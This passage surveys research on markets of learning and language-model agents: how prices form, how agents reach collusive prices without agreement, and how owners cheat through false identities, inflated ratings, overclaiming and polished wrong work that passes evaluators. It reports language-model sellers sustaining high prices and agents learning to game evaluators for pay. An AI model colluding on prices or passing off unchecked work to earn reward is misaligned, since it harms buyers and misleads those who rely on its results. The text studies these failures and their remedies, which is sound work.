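A simpler explanation for the weak response of production is that the penalty for moving was small and farmers were already picking nearly all they could. To check this, Johanson and colleagues added a trading post that bought and sold unlimited fruit at a fixed price. When the penalty for moving was four times as large, production rose smoothly with the post's price. Without the post, agents facing that penalty hardly traded at all. Setting a price from outside is useful in the audit because it separates how agents respond to prices from how prices form.

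Prices also varied with local scarcity. One map had an apple-rich region, a banana-rich region and a neutral region between them. When thick walls kept the players apart, an apple cost a third of a banana where apples were plentiful and three bananas where they were rare. Without walls, the price was the same everywhere. With thin walls that players could trade across, prices differed less, and some agents in the middle learned to profit from the gap. When the middle region had only a quarter of its usual trees, half of its agents became merchants who bought fruit cheaply on one side and sold it on the other. They earned 22% to 32% more than their neighbours who only farmed.

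### Trading rules that spoil the price

Small changes to the trading rules broke the link between price and scarcity. In one version, the program swapped goods only when two offers matched exactly, and almost no apples changed hands in 4 of 14 settings. In two others, with two and five times as many banana trees, an apple still cost only two thirds of a banana when it should have cost more than one. An agent that tried a more generous offer had to wait for a partner to notice and match it, so populations tended to get stuck at whatever price came first.

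In another version, players could accept the best nearby offer with a single action. They traded more and earned more in total. But farmers of one kind learned to make all the offers while the others learned only to accept, and in all 14 settings the price moved in favour of those making the offers. With equal numbers of trees, the price of an apple fell to 0.83 bananas, and Banana Farmers earned almost 1,500 per game while Apple Farmers earned just over 1,000. Because this rule raised total earnings but made the price less informative, a designer can't take high total earnings as evidence that prices are right.

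The agents did not learn to trade by dropping fruit or handing it over, because nothing made the other player give anything back. Removing the hunger penalty also prevented trade, since agents ate their fruit before they could try offering it. Johanson and colleagues trained only one population per setting, so individual prices could differ in a rerun, though the overall patterns are clear enough.

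### Later tests

*Adaptive Agents in Spatial Double-Auction Markets* (2025) also combines learning with distance by simulating firms that sell industrial by-products and learn what to charge given the cost of transport. They trade in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both name prices. Trade settled into stable patterns, but this doesn't show that prices were informative, since bids can also settle on a wrong price.

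Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, tested prices where the right answer was known. Language models received private clues and traded in a prediction market, whose price should combine those clues. The typical market managed this in the easier of four arrangements of clues and did worse in the harder ones, where an agent had to reason through more than two levels of what others know about one another. Telling the agents how they had done before did not help. Three months later, frontier models did better in the three easier arrangements but not in the hardest, where prices that had strongly favored the wrong answer moved to near 50%, which is safer but no more informative.

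Qian's results suggest that a small change in supply or demand may be a poor test of language-model agents. In one experiment, 20 agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions. One reward peaked at 8.4 at the twelfth position, and a bonus of 6 applied at position zero. The group gathered at or near the reward's peak in seven of eight runs, and at the bonus in the eighth. Raising the bonus to 6.5 did not move the group there, but lowering the peak reward to 2.4 moved the whole group to the bonus in every run. Qian treats this comparison as exploratory, but it supports trying large changes and repeating each one before concluding that a price doesn't respond.

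### When one agent holds nearly all the money

Qian (July 2026) also ran a betting market among agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. In each of 40 rounds, the agents divided their wealth among eight possible states of a small world, and those who had bet on the true state shared the pool in proportion to their bets. Three agents read the same hidden bit, one perfectly and the other two through sensors that were wrong 10% and 25% of the time. In all five runs, the agent with the perfect reading ended with at least 99.9% of the wealth.

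A modest information advantage can make one agent much richer than another because it compounds. A perfect reading of the bit carries 0.693 nats of information, and a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time carries 0.368. If agents bet in proportion to their beliefs, theory predicts that the natural log of the better-informed agent's wealth relative to the other's will grow by the difference, 0.325, in an average round. After 40 rounds, that adds up to 13, which would make the better-informed agent about 440,000 times as rich. In a separate test based on the agents' stated beliefs, Qian found that relative growth matched relative information to within 0.046.

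The odds in such a market are an average of the agents' beliefs weighted by wealth, so they converge to the beliefs of the richest agent. Suppose that agent has 99.9% of the money and gives some state a 25% chance. If another agent then gets strong evidence and raises its estimate to 50%, the odds move only from 25% to 25.025%.

In Qian's market this did no harm, because the richest agent already knew everything the others could tell it. It could do harm in markets where poorer agents know something the richest doesn't. If two agents each read a separate bit and one goes broke, prices stop reflecting the bit it read. The richest agent's sensor could also fail later, when no other agent has enough money to correct the odds. An audit can test for these problems by giving a poor agent new evidence and checking whether the price moves.

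Wealth also depended partly on luck. Qian ran a market with two clones that saw the same signal and should have ended equally rich. In two of the four runs that produced a result, the clones split their combined wealth 75% to 25% in one and 62.5% to 37.5% in the other. Qian attributes this to the agents betting nearly everything each round, which made one chance difference between the clones' bets permanent.

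Limiting how much of its wealth an agent can bet, or guaranteeing each agent a minimum level of wealth, would help the price reflect more agents' opinions, but badly informed agents would also keep their influence for longer. Qian suggests rerunning the clone test with each change. Concentration of wealth matters less where each agent's bid is fixed, as in Qi and colleagues' market.

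## Whether learning bidders collude

An audit can show that a price is wrong without showing why. The bidders may have stopped competing, which they can do without an agreement. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, use "algorithmic collusion" to mean uncompetitive prices that learning agents reach without being programmed to.

### Low bids and high asks

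In a market for the right to act, bidders collude by bidding low. Suppose a turn in a first-price auction is worth 10 to A and 8 to B. If they compete, A has to bid about 8 to win. If both have learned to bid 40% of their valuations, they bid 4 and 3.20. A wins either way, so the turn still goes to the agent that values it more. But the agent that took the previous step receives 4 instead of 8. If that step cost it 5, it will stop working, and the group loses the 5 it would have gained from the job.

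B could do better in this sale by bidding 4.10, whereas a lone buyer bids low because it has no rival. B benefits from low bidding only over many sales, because it also pays little in those where it has the higher valuation.

Agents that bid for tasks by stating the payment they want collude by asking too much. Suppose a task costs A 2 and B 3. If they compete, the buyer pays about 3. If both ask for three times their cost, they ask for 6 and 9, A still does the work, and the buyer pays 6. This changes only how the gain is split if the task is worth 10 to the buyer, but if it is worth 5, the buyer declines and the group loses the gain of 3 from having A do it.

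### Experimenting in step

Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game*, reduce a procurement auction to one choice. Each bidder asks either a fair price or 30% more. With two equal bidders and a contract worth 1, a bidder earns:

| Its own ask | Rival asks the fair price | Rival asks 30% more |
|---|---|---|
| Fair price | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 30% more | 0 | 0.325 |

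A bidder earns more by asking the fair price, whatever its rival does, but both bidders earn more if both ask high than if both ask the fair price. An agent that experiments at random moments will eventually discover that asking the fair price while its rival asks high earns 0.50. But if two copies of one algorithm start with the same estimates and always experiment at the same time, they always ask the same price. Each then earns 0.25 at the fair price and 0.325 at the higher price, and neither ever earns 0.50. Both therefore learn to ask high, even if neither has any information about the other.

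### The early experiments

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues published the best-known experiment in 2020, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Their agents were two sellers that named prices. A seller's price works like an ask, except that in this market the cheaper seller attracts more of the customers instead of all of them. A seller with price p, facing a rival with price p′, sells

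e^(4(2 − p)) / (e^(4(2 − p)) + e^(4(2 − p′)) + 1)

units, and each unit costs 1 to produce. The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy from neither. At three possible prices, this gives the following profits:

| Own price | Rival charges 1.9 | Rival charges 1.7 | Rival charges 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.337 | 0.231 | 0.136 |
| 1.7 | 0.400 | 0.304 | 0.198 |
| 1.5 | 0.374 | 0.316 | 0.234 |

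Two sellers who both charge 1.9 each earn more than if both charged 1.5, but either could gain by cutting its price to 1.7. With the full range of prices, the competitive price, at which neither seller gains by changing its price alone, is about 1.47. The monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit, is about 1.93.

Each seller used Q-learning with 15 possible prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Its state was the pair of prices from the previous round, so it had 225 states and 3,375 Q-values to learn. The learning rate was 0.15 and the discount factor 0.95. The sellers experimented often at first and less over time. After about a million rounds, their profits were typically around 70% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

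To find out why, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained seller to cut its price for a single round. The rival cut its price too, and then both prices climbed back, which the researchers interpreted as punishment. In the table, a seller that drops from 1.9 to 1.7 gains 0.063 in that round. If the cut leads to one round in which both sellers charge 1.5, the seller then loses 0.103, or 0.098 after discounting, so the cut doesn't pay.

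Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, studied whether Q-learning bidders collude in auctions for an item that each valued at 1. The bidders competed in second-price auctions, but in first-price auctions their average bid fell to 0.24.

The payment rule affects how easily a bidder finds a profitable higher bid by chance. Suppose two bidders each value winning at 1, bid 0.20 and win half the time, for an average profit of 0.40. In a first-price auction, raising the bid to 0.25 earns 0.75, but raising it to 0.70 earns only 0.30, and any bid above 0.60 earns less than staying at 0.20. In a second-price auction, every higher bid earns 0.80. Winners in a first-price auction also gain by lowering their bids until they barely win, which brings bids back down after a burst of experiments, whereas winners in a second-price auction have no such incentive.

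The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from German petrol stations. Bichler and colleagues describe a study in which margins rose by 28% in local markets with two stations once both adopted pricing software, while stations without a local competitor did not change their prices. Better demand forecasting would also have helped the stations without a local competitor, so reduced competition is the more likely cause of the higher margins.

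### Punishment or habit

If trained agents punish price cuts, collusion should be hard to disturb, because any agent that tries to compete will end up worse off. Frick's *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) gives the strongest recent evidence that they do. He replaced the Q-tables with neural networks that can choose any price in the range, and these reached an average of about 30% of the possible profit gain within 50,000 rounds. At one price change an hour, that is about six years, compared with more than a century for a million rounds. In 36% of his tests, a seller that cut its price for one round lost more from the rival's response than it gained from the cut.

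In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (October 2026) examined whether learning sellers keep prices high by punishing price cuts. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers in the same market as Calvano and colleagues and reproduced the original result. The average collusion index, which is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price, was 0.67. After one seller was forced to cut its price, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and in 98% of pairs both prices returned to their earlier levels.

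Then they stopped all learning and paired sellers from different training runs. A seller that had learned to charge a high price and punish price cuts could do the same with a new partner. Across 2,000 new pairings, the index dropped from 0.67 to 0.13. It dropped just as far when both sellers had settled on the same price during training.

This test doesn't settle the matter by itself. Two sellers could each punish their own partner under different conventions and fail to coordinate with a stranger, much as drivers from two countries might each keep strictly to a different side of the road. The audit's other tests address this possibility:

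- When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced a seller to *raise* its price to the monopoly level, its partner responded by cutting in 960 of 1,024 pairs. Punishing a partner for moving towards the monopoly price makes little sense for a cartel, although some theoretical punishment rules do react to any departure from the usual price.
- They matched each seller with a scripted partner that charged a high price until somebody undercut it, then competed forever. Within four rounds, 77% of the sellers had undercut it.
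- Two sellers that no longer learn turn each pair of prices into one fixed next pair. In 914 of the 1,024 trained pairs, all 225 starting points led to the same final prices. Prices would therefore have returned after any disturbance at all. Even sellers with random Q-values returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time.

They also calculated the best long-run plan against each trained partner, taking its reactions into account. A single-round price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues had reported, but the best plan raised a seller's profit by an average of 17.5%. The sellers never found such a plan because they had almost stopped experimenting by the time prices settled. The audit included hand-written punishment rules that fit in the same Q-table, so the sellers could have represented a real punishment strategy but didn't learn one.

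Of these results, the 17.5% figure is the strongest evidence against the punishment interpretation, because effective punishment should leave no better plan. It also weakens Frick's evidence, which rests on one-round cuts. In his own tests, 41% of cuts were unprofitable after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to competitive, so a figure of 36% is weak evidence of punishment.

The audit covers small Q-tables in one market, and it does not lower the high prices. Swapping partners reduces collusion only temporarily if agents keep learning. When Calvano and colleagues swapped partners, the sellers' share of the possible profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds.

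### Agents that cannot collude

In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (June 2026) proved that a broad class of learners, called domination-avoiding agents, ends up at competitive prices. An action is empirically dominated if some other single action would have earned strictly more in nearly every round so far. Domination-avoiding agents almost never choose such actions in the long run.

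The table of profits shows how the proof works. A price of 1.9 earns less than 1.7 against all three of the rival's prices, so both sellers learn from their records to stop using it. While the rival still charged 1.9, 1.7 was the best reply. Once rounds with a rival price of 1.9 are a tiny share of the record, 1.5 earns more than 1.7 in nearly all the other rounds, so the sellers stop using 1.7 as well. Prices that are too low are eliminated in the same way, starting from the lowest.

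Nisan and Zerah prove that this chain of eliminations happens in any game with finitely many actions if every player avoids dominated actions. When two equal sellers have the demand formula above and can choose among prices spaced at most ε apart on both sides of the competitive price, the share of rounds in which both stay within 2ε of the competitive price approaches 100%.

Many standard methods qualify, including multiplicative weights, which repeatedly shifts probability towards actions that have done well. Agents that remember past prices also qualify if they run a separate qualifying learner for each remembered situation. Q-learning does not qualify, because it counts future rewards. A Q-learner may not cut its price if it estimates that a price war would follow, even if the cut has always raised its profit in that round. The audit also suggests a simpler reason, that Q-learners stop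 trying other prices.

A weaker and more common guarantee is that an agent has no external regret, meaning that no single fixed action would have earned it more on average than what it actually did. Nisan and Zerah show that such agents can still keep prices arbitrarily high. Suppose every customer in a market buys from one of two sellers, production is free and the competitive price is 2. Both sellers charge 10 in 99% of rounds and 1,000 in the rest, always in the same rounds. Each earns about 9.9 per round. A seller that always charged 8 would earn about 7.1, because it would give up the high earnings in the rounds at 1,000. One that always charged slightly under 1,000 would earn about 9.8, because it would sell almost nothing in the other rounds. Neither seller has external regret, yet customers pay at least five times the competitive price.

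The competitive-price result does not carry over directly to auctions, because all losing bids earn nothing. No losing bid is strictly better than another, so a bad bid may not count as dominated. Two bidders that always bid the same low amount would still fail the condition, since a slightly higher bid would have done better every time. Nisan and Zerah also cite an earlier proof for markets where the lowest price wins every customer, but it covers a narrower class of agents.

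Agents in a chain of auctions have to consider the price their work will sell for when they bid. They can probably do this without becoming able to collude if they ignore how their current bids will affect their rivals' later bids, as the myopic agents in Chang and colleagues' proof do.

### Unequal bidders, and more of them

Most of the early experiments used two identical agents. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, let one seller stop experimenting sooner than the other. The slower seller kept learning after its rival had settled, and exploited the rival. It became difficult for both sellers to earn high profits at the same time.

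Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, asked which trained agent owners would choose and how fast they would let it keep learning. The agents met new partners for 10,000 rounds, or about three months at one price change every 15 minutes. When sellers had equal costs, the choices that were best replies to each other produced a profit-based collusion index of about 0.5 to 0.7. When one seller's cost was 1 and the other's 0.8, collusion did not last, because the lower-cost seller had more to gain by competing. Calvano and colleagues had reported an index of 0.76 with a larger difference in costs, but their sellers had identical learning settings.

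The procurement game shows the effect of more bidders. Sadoune and colleagues ran 100 auctions with each of five learning methods and repeated this 100 times. The figures are the share of auctions in which every bidder asked for 30% more:

| Learning method | Two equal bidders | Two unequal | Five equal | Five unequal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper confidence bound | 58% | 55% | 43% | 8% |
| Deep Q-learning | 16% | 17% | 2% | 2% |
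| PPO for several agents | 10% | 11% | 1% | 1% |
| Thompson sampling | 4% | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Random experiments that become rarer | 3% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Upper confidence bound agents add a bonus to rarely tried options, as Weed and colleagues' bidders do. The rule has no randomness, so equal bidders that start alike tend to make the same choices. In the two-bidder auctions, they chose differently only 2% of the time, which fits the explanation that they experiment at the same time. Five unequal bidders earn different rewards, stop doing so and mostly stop colluding.

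The low figures for deep Q-learning are weaker evidence against collusion, because the bidders had probably learned very little in 100 auctions. They asked different prices 47% of the time. Two bidders choosing by coin toss would do so 50% of the time, and would both ask high 25% of the time.

### Mixed language models

Language models can reach high prices without training in the market. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in a version of Calvano and colleagues' market, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Each seller was a low-cost model from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek with reasoning set to the minimum. It was told to maximise long-run profit and could see the last 20 rounds and its own short notes. Lee ran each combination 20 times for 200 rounds. An index compares profits with the competitive and monopoly levels.

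| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

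The GPT markets have a negative profit index because prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers left. The index alone would make this look like fierce competition. Similarly, in 4 of 20 Gemini runs, all the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit, while describing this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

Mixing models did not reliably restore competition. The average index was 0.31 for mixed markets and 0.40 for single-model markets, a difference that chance could easily produce. Adding Gemini tended to raise the index because Gemini opened and settled highest. Only the market with one of each model was clearly less collusive than the average single-model market, and that difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

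Prices in these markets stayed high although sellers rarely punished undercutting. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude cut their prices after a rival's new undercut only about one time in five. Sellers that priced slightly below the leader earned more than it did. DeepSeek earned the most in mixed markets, followed by Claude and then Gemini. The experiment used cheap models with almost no reasoning, so it is weak evidence about stronger ones. Stronger models might find the profitable price cuts or might learn to punish them.

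### Remedies and their measured effects

The simplest remedy in Banchio and Skrzypacz's experiments is the second-price auction, where bids did not collapse. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) objects that this result comes entirely from Q-learning, whereas the main bidding programs on large advertising platforms spread a fixed budget over many auctions. The result may therefore depend more on the algorithm than on the auction format. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) likewise ties the finding to specific versions of Q-learning with identical bidders.

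In a chain of auctions without clones, a second-price rule either needs a subsidy or underpays earlier agents. It also gives less protection against bidders who can agree on a winner. If the chosen winner bids 10 and the others bid 0, a bidder who breaks the agreement has to pay 10 to win.

**Feedback.** Banchio and Skrzypacz's other remedy is to keep the first-price auction and tell every bidder the lowest bid that would have won. Suppose an agent values the item at 1, bids 0.20 and loses, and then learns that 0.25 would have won. It can calculate that a bid of 0.25 would have earned 0.75 and a bid of 0.40 would have earned 0.60, and so correct its Q-values for every bid at once without having to try each one. In their simulations, this made first-price auctions more competitive again. The bidding networks in Gemp and colleagues' first-price markets learn only from wins and losses, so they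 might benefit from the same feedback.

Feedback could instead help agents collude if they react to their rivals' past bids, since they need to see a rival lower its bid before they can respond. Sivachandran and Paleja tested this in a market where sellers choose quantities instead of prices, using random noise to hide rivals' exact choices. The noise reduced collusion but did not eliminate it.

Five unequal bidders nearly eliminated high asks in the procurement game, but four Claude sellers still had an index of 0.79, so adding bidders is an unreliable remedy when they all behave alike. Offering more possible prices did more to reduce collusion among the Q-learners. In the audit, increasing the number of prices from 15 to 200 over the same range lowered the index from 0.64 to 0.23 for the same amount of training, since the sellers had many more situations to learn about. More experimenting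 also helps. Bichler and colleagues cite a study in which Q-learners that experimented enough did not collude at all.

*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, September 2026) proposes a method called CURB, which makes two changes to the agents' training.

The first change penalizes an agent for reacting to a rival's price cuts. The program counts a price as a cut if it is below the median of recent prices, and compares how the agent behaves after cuts and after other prices. Suppose an agent charges 1.9 in 90% of rounds and 1.5 in 10% when its rival has kept its price up, but 1.9 in 20% and 1.5 in 80% after a cut. The distance between these two patterns is half the sum of the differences, or (0.7 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.7. With a penalty strength of 0.2, the agent loses 0.14 of reward per round, which is large compared with the 0.337 earned by colluding.

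The second change adds invented experiences in which the agent cuts its price and the rival does not respond to the agent's training data. These raise the agent's estimate of the value of a price cut. Without them, two agents that ignore each other might both keep charging the monopoly price.

With two Q-learning sellers, CURB lowered the profit-based index from 0.88 to about 0.003. The penalty alone partly reduced collusion, and the invented experiences alone had almost no effect. Two platform rules that steer customers according to price during training lowered the index to 0.07 and 0.04. With three sellers, CURB needed a penalty strength of 0.5 to bring the index close to zero. It also worked when sellers chose quantities, and it substantially reduced collusion among agents that used neural networks.

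Sivachandran and Paleja prove that a strong enough penalty removes any equilibrium that depends on punishment, but the proof covers only two players. If the audit is right, something other than punishment keeps these prices high, and the proof does not address it. The method could still work in the experiments for a different reason. Price cuts are more profitable when the rival no longer reacts, and the invented experiences include a cut that the agent would otherwise have stopped trying.

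CURB also must be built into each agent's training, and calculating the invented experiences requires knowing what a cut would earn. A platform can't impose CURB on agents it doesn't own, and their owners would lose profit by adopting it.

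## False identities, overclaiming and other manipulation

Bidders can hold prices down together only while their rivals cooperate, but an owner can also cheat alone, for example by entering under several names or promising work it can't do. Some owners will do this deliberately, and some agents may learn to do the same through trial and reward.

### One bidder with two names

Suppose agent A values a pair of tasks at 10, agent B values the pair at 8, and neither has any use for one task alone. With honest bids and Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, A wins both tasks and pays 8. B can do better by entering as two bidders, B1 and B2, who each bid 10 for a different task, so that their bids total 20 against A's 10.

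| Winner | Others' best welfare without it | Others' welfare with it | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1, on task 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B2, on task 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

B wins both tasks and pays nothing, and the group loses 2. If B valued the pair at only 1, the same bids would still win and the group would lose 9. The usual argument for honest bidding fails because the bid under each of B's names lowers the payment under the other.

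*The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) gives a milder case. One bidder values each task at 7 and the pair at 14, and a rival values the pair at 12. If the first bidder uses one name, it pays 12. If it uses two, it pays 12 − 7 = 5 for each task, or 10 in total. The bidder with the higher value wins either way, but with two names it pays too little.

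Yokoo and colleagues also prove by contradiction that no auction for combinations of tasks can both always pick the best division and make honest bidding under a single name every bidder's best choice.

1. Two small bidders each want a different task and value it at 10. A large bidder values the pair at 11. The small bidders should win. Either would still win if it claimed a value just above 1, so the auction can't charge it much more than 1 without giving it a reason to understate its value.
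2. Now a single bidder values each task at 10 and the pair at 20, against the same large bidder. It could pose as the two small bidders and pay about 2, so the auction can't charge it more than that.
3. Finally, a bidder values each task at 5 and the pair at 10. The large bidder should win. But by claiming 10 per task, this bidder would win both and pay about 2, for a profit of 8. It therefore has a reason to lie.

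Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, agents cannot gain by bidding under false names when every reported valuation satisfies gross substitutes, the condition that also guarantees supporting prices. The risk arises with complementary tasks, such as the pair that A wants.

Several auctions resist false names, and *False-name-Proof Combinatorial Auction Mechanisms* (2010) lists designs for many settings, including procurement. These auctions can lose much of the possible welfare. Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta (2014), in *False-Name Bidding and Economic Efficiency in Combinatorial Auctions*, cite a proof that, under a technical condition, every such auction sometimes achieves at most 2/(m + 1) of the best welfare with m tasks, or about 18% with ten tasks.

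They recommend keeping Vickrey-Clarke-Groves when tasks are only mildly complementary. Let α be the largest factor by which a task's added value can grow as a bidder's bundle grows. If one bidder uses false names, welfare at an equilibrium is at least 1/(1 + α) of the best possible. In one of their examples, a company values a first broadband licence at $1 billion and a second at a further $7 billion, so α is 7 and the guarantee is one eighth, though false names only halve welfare there. For A, a task alone is worth nothing, so α has no limit and the guarantee disappears.

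A first-price auction removes B's profit more simply, because B's two names would have to bid more than 10 in total and pay all of it for tasks worth 8. The designer then has to accept bids below the agents' true values.

This fraud appears in the records as two accounts that repeatedly win matching tasks at prices near zero. The designer can also detect it with the audit described earlier, provided both accounts are removed at once. In the example, the group's gain then rises from 8 to 10. An owner that runs the whole team can avoid the problem by issuing the identities itself. For open markets, Tomašev and colleagues propose verifiable credentials, which would let agents prove facts about themselves.

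### Invented reputations

False identities can also be used to inflate ratings. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) describes a study by Xiong and colleagues of public registries on three blockchains, where AI agents list themselves and collect ratings. Depending on the chain, 59% to 91% of reviewers looked like members of coordinated campaigns, because their accounts shared a first source of funds. Shared funding is only suggestive evidence, but over 98% of the ratings also had no record of a payment or a task. A single top rating raised the typical rated agent's score above 90, and posting one cost between $0.003 and $0.055.

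AgentValve replaces the score with limits on trust. Each agent sets how much money it will risk on another, and a payment goes through only if a chain of these limits can cover it. If honest agents extend a total of 20 to a group of fraudsters, the group can put at most 20 of the honest agents' money at risk, even if its members trust one another with thousands. This cap held in tests with up to 10,000 false identities. However, approving a common payment costs $0.04 to $0.21, and even the lowest fee is about 40 times what the mirror-descent market spent on a whole News Market task. Honest newcomers must also pay a fee to get their first link.

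*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested how well language models detect false sellers. In its "Lemon Market", twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One owner controlled up to nine of the sellers and advertised poor cars as better ones. A buyer who paid $45,000 for a "mint" car and got a poor one received a car worth $5,000 to them. Each round, buyers saw up to five listings, along with the share of good reviews among each seller's last ten. When a false seller's share fell below 30%, the owner retired that name and opened another, which started at 80%.

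Three false sellers together took under 5% of revenue. Nine took 10% to 17%, depending on whether the buyers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4, though they made up three quarters of the sellers. Much of the damage was lost trade, since buyers made about six purchases per round instead of ten.

Prompting Gemini buyers to compare prices, descriptions and reputations cut the false sellers' revenue share by about 30% when there were six false sellers. Karten and colleagues also trained a small buyer model, Qwen 3.5 9B. Its detection rate rose from 88% to 92%, but it bought from honest sellers only 17% to 33% of the time. The starting score of 80% made the fraud easier because a new name looked much better than a used one. A lower starting score would remove that advantage but make entry harder for honest newcomers. Each setting had only three runs.

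### Winning the work and failing to deliver

The overconfident bidders in MarketBench made honest mistakes about their own abilities, but an agent can also overclaim on purpose. Suppose a task pays $0.60, and a careless agent spends $0.01 on an answer that is right 10% of the time. If the buyer pays in advance, the agent earns $0.59. If the buyer pays only for a correct answer, the agent still earns 0.1 × $0.60 − $0.01 = $0.05 on average, and a capable agent loses the work. If the agent must also put down a deposit that it forfeits when it fails, careless bidding becomes unprofitable once the deposit exceeds about $0.06.

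That figure holds only if the check is perfect. If 60% of wrong answers pass, the careless agent gets paid 64% of the time, and the deposit has to exceed $1.04. Honest agents lose deposits too. One that succeeds 80% of the time would fail and get caught in 8% of tasks, losing about $0.08 per task on average. Large deposits also shut out good agents that have little money.

Reputation doesn't require agents to lock up money, but an agent can earn a good record on twenty small jobs and then take payment for a large one it never intended to do. Zhou and colleagues suggest that when a task is unlike those behind an agent's record, it should go to the strongest agent by default, or another agent should need a bigger lead to get it.

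In *SYLVA*, Zhao (2026) placed agents built to cheat in a task market with most of these defences. The job is to process an invoice in four steps, from currency conversion to the final payment. Agents charge fixed fees rather than bidding in an auction, and a router picks one for each step using past results and price. The platform holds the buyer's money until the buyer accepts the result. If the buyer rejects it, at least three other agents redo the disputed steps from the recorded inputs, and only the agent at fault loses part of its deposit.

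An agent can also decline a task. Suppose it gains 1 for success, loses 0.60 for failure and gains 0.08 for declining. It should attempt the task only if its chance of success is above (0.60 + 0.08) / (1 + 0.60) = 42.5%. If the penalty for declining were the same as for failing, it would do better to guess every time.

Zhao simulated 64 agents over 1,600 jobs. A quarter of the agents were cheats that charged 20% less than the others and invented figures, which passed a basic check 60% of the time.

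| Version | Jobs completed | Accurate agents wrongly penalised | Jobs until cheats had 5% of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 83.4% | 2.0% | 172 |
| Declining punished like failure | 77.6% | 1.8% | 492 |
| No random checks | 73.8% | 2.0% | 384 |
| Whole chain blamed for each failure | 13.7% | 21.7% | 260 |

Blaming everyone did by far the most harm. Accurate agents lost their standing because of other agents' mistakes, and the router stopped choosing them. It is uncertain how random checks affected how long the cheats survived, because the effect varied widely across the five runs.

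The simulation gave the system an important advantage, because the program already knew the right result of each step when it traced a fault. The live version relies on agreement among the agents that redo the work, and Zhao's test of it covered only 19 blockchain transactions. An owner with enough false identities could supply those agents too. The simulated cheats also followed fixed scripts and did not adapt as real ones would.

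Zhao then added 120 resellers, which passed on other agents' work at a markup and started with 4.9-star ratings. Zhao also added 12 accounts that traded with one another to look busy. When a ratings leaderboard chose the agents, the original agents' share of revenue fell almost to zero. With SYLVA's router, which ignores ratings and marks agents down for high fees, they kept 86%. The 12 accounts also lost money because each fake trade incurred a charge. That charge was 20% of a normal fee in the simulation but is only 1% in the live version.

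### Draining a subsidy

*SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between AI agents, lists wash trading, where one owner trades with itself, among the uses of multiple identities. A small charge deters wash trading only if the fake trades bring in less than the charge, and they can bring in far more where a platform adds money to every sale.

Under the Vickrey rule in a chain of auctions, the platform pays the difference between the two highest bids, so an agent that wins two steps in a row can profit by inflating its own bid. A buyer and a seller can do the same together. If the best rival bids 0.50 and the buyer bids 100, the two share 99.50 of the platform's money, and a 1% charge on the sale would recover only 1.

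The platform could refuse bids above the job's final reward. With a reward of 1, the pair would get at most 0.50 from that sale, but it could repeat the sale. For example, an owner with a French-to-Spanish translator and a Spanish-to-French one can pass the same job back and forth and collect a subsidy each time. Limiting the total subsidy per job would prevent this, but it would also hurt honest chains that need large subsidies, such as those in Gemp and colleagues' translation market.

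The designer can detect the fraud by comparing each winning bid with what the buyer later earned from the job. The safest remedy is a credit-conserving rule, which creates no extra credit for agents to extract, though it underpays early agents when competition is weak.

### Work that only looks right

When payment depends on an evaluator's verdict, an agent earns money by passing the evaluation, which may be easier than doing the work. Suppose careful work costs 0.10 and passes 90% of the time, while a polished wrong answer costs 0.02 and passes 60% of the time. At a price of 0.50, careful work earns 0.35 on average and the polished answer earns 0.28. At a price of 0.20, careful work earns 0.08 and the polished answer earns 0.10. Competition that pushes the price down can therefore make cheating more profitable than careful work. An agent trained on the evaluator's verdicts would learn to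 cheat without intending to deceive.

If the platform thoroughly inspects a random 10% of accepted work, it catches the polished answer in 6% of attempts. At a price of 0.20, a deposit of about 0.34 would then make careful work pay better again, assuming that careful work never fails an inspection.

Language models seem to judge the work they buy unevenly. Liu, Shang and Jin (2026), in *When Agent Markets Arrive*, ran the test market Diagon with 25 agents built on five families of models. The agents hired one another for coding, data and office tasks through sealed first-price bids. After seeing the result, the buyer chose to pay between 50% and 100% of the agreed price. Buyers could tell excellent work from obvious failures, but among tasks that scored below half marks, payment correlated only weakly with quality (0.16). About 42% of deals ended in a dispute, and the rate did not fall over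 time.

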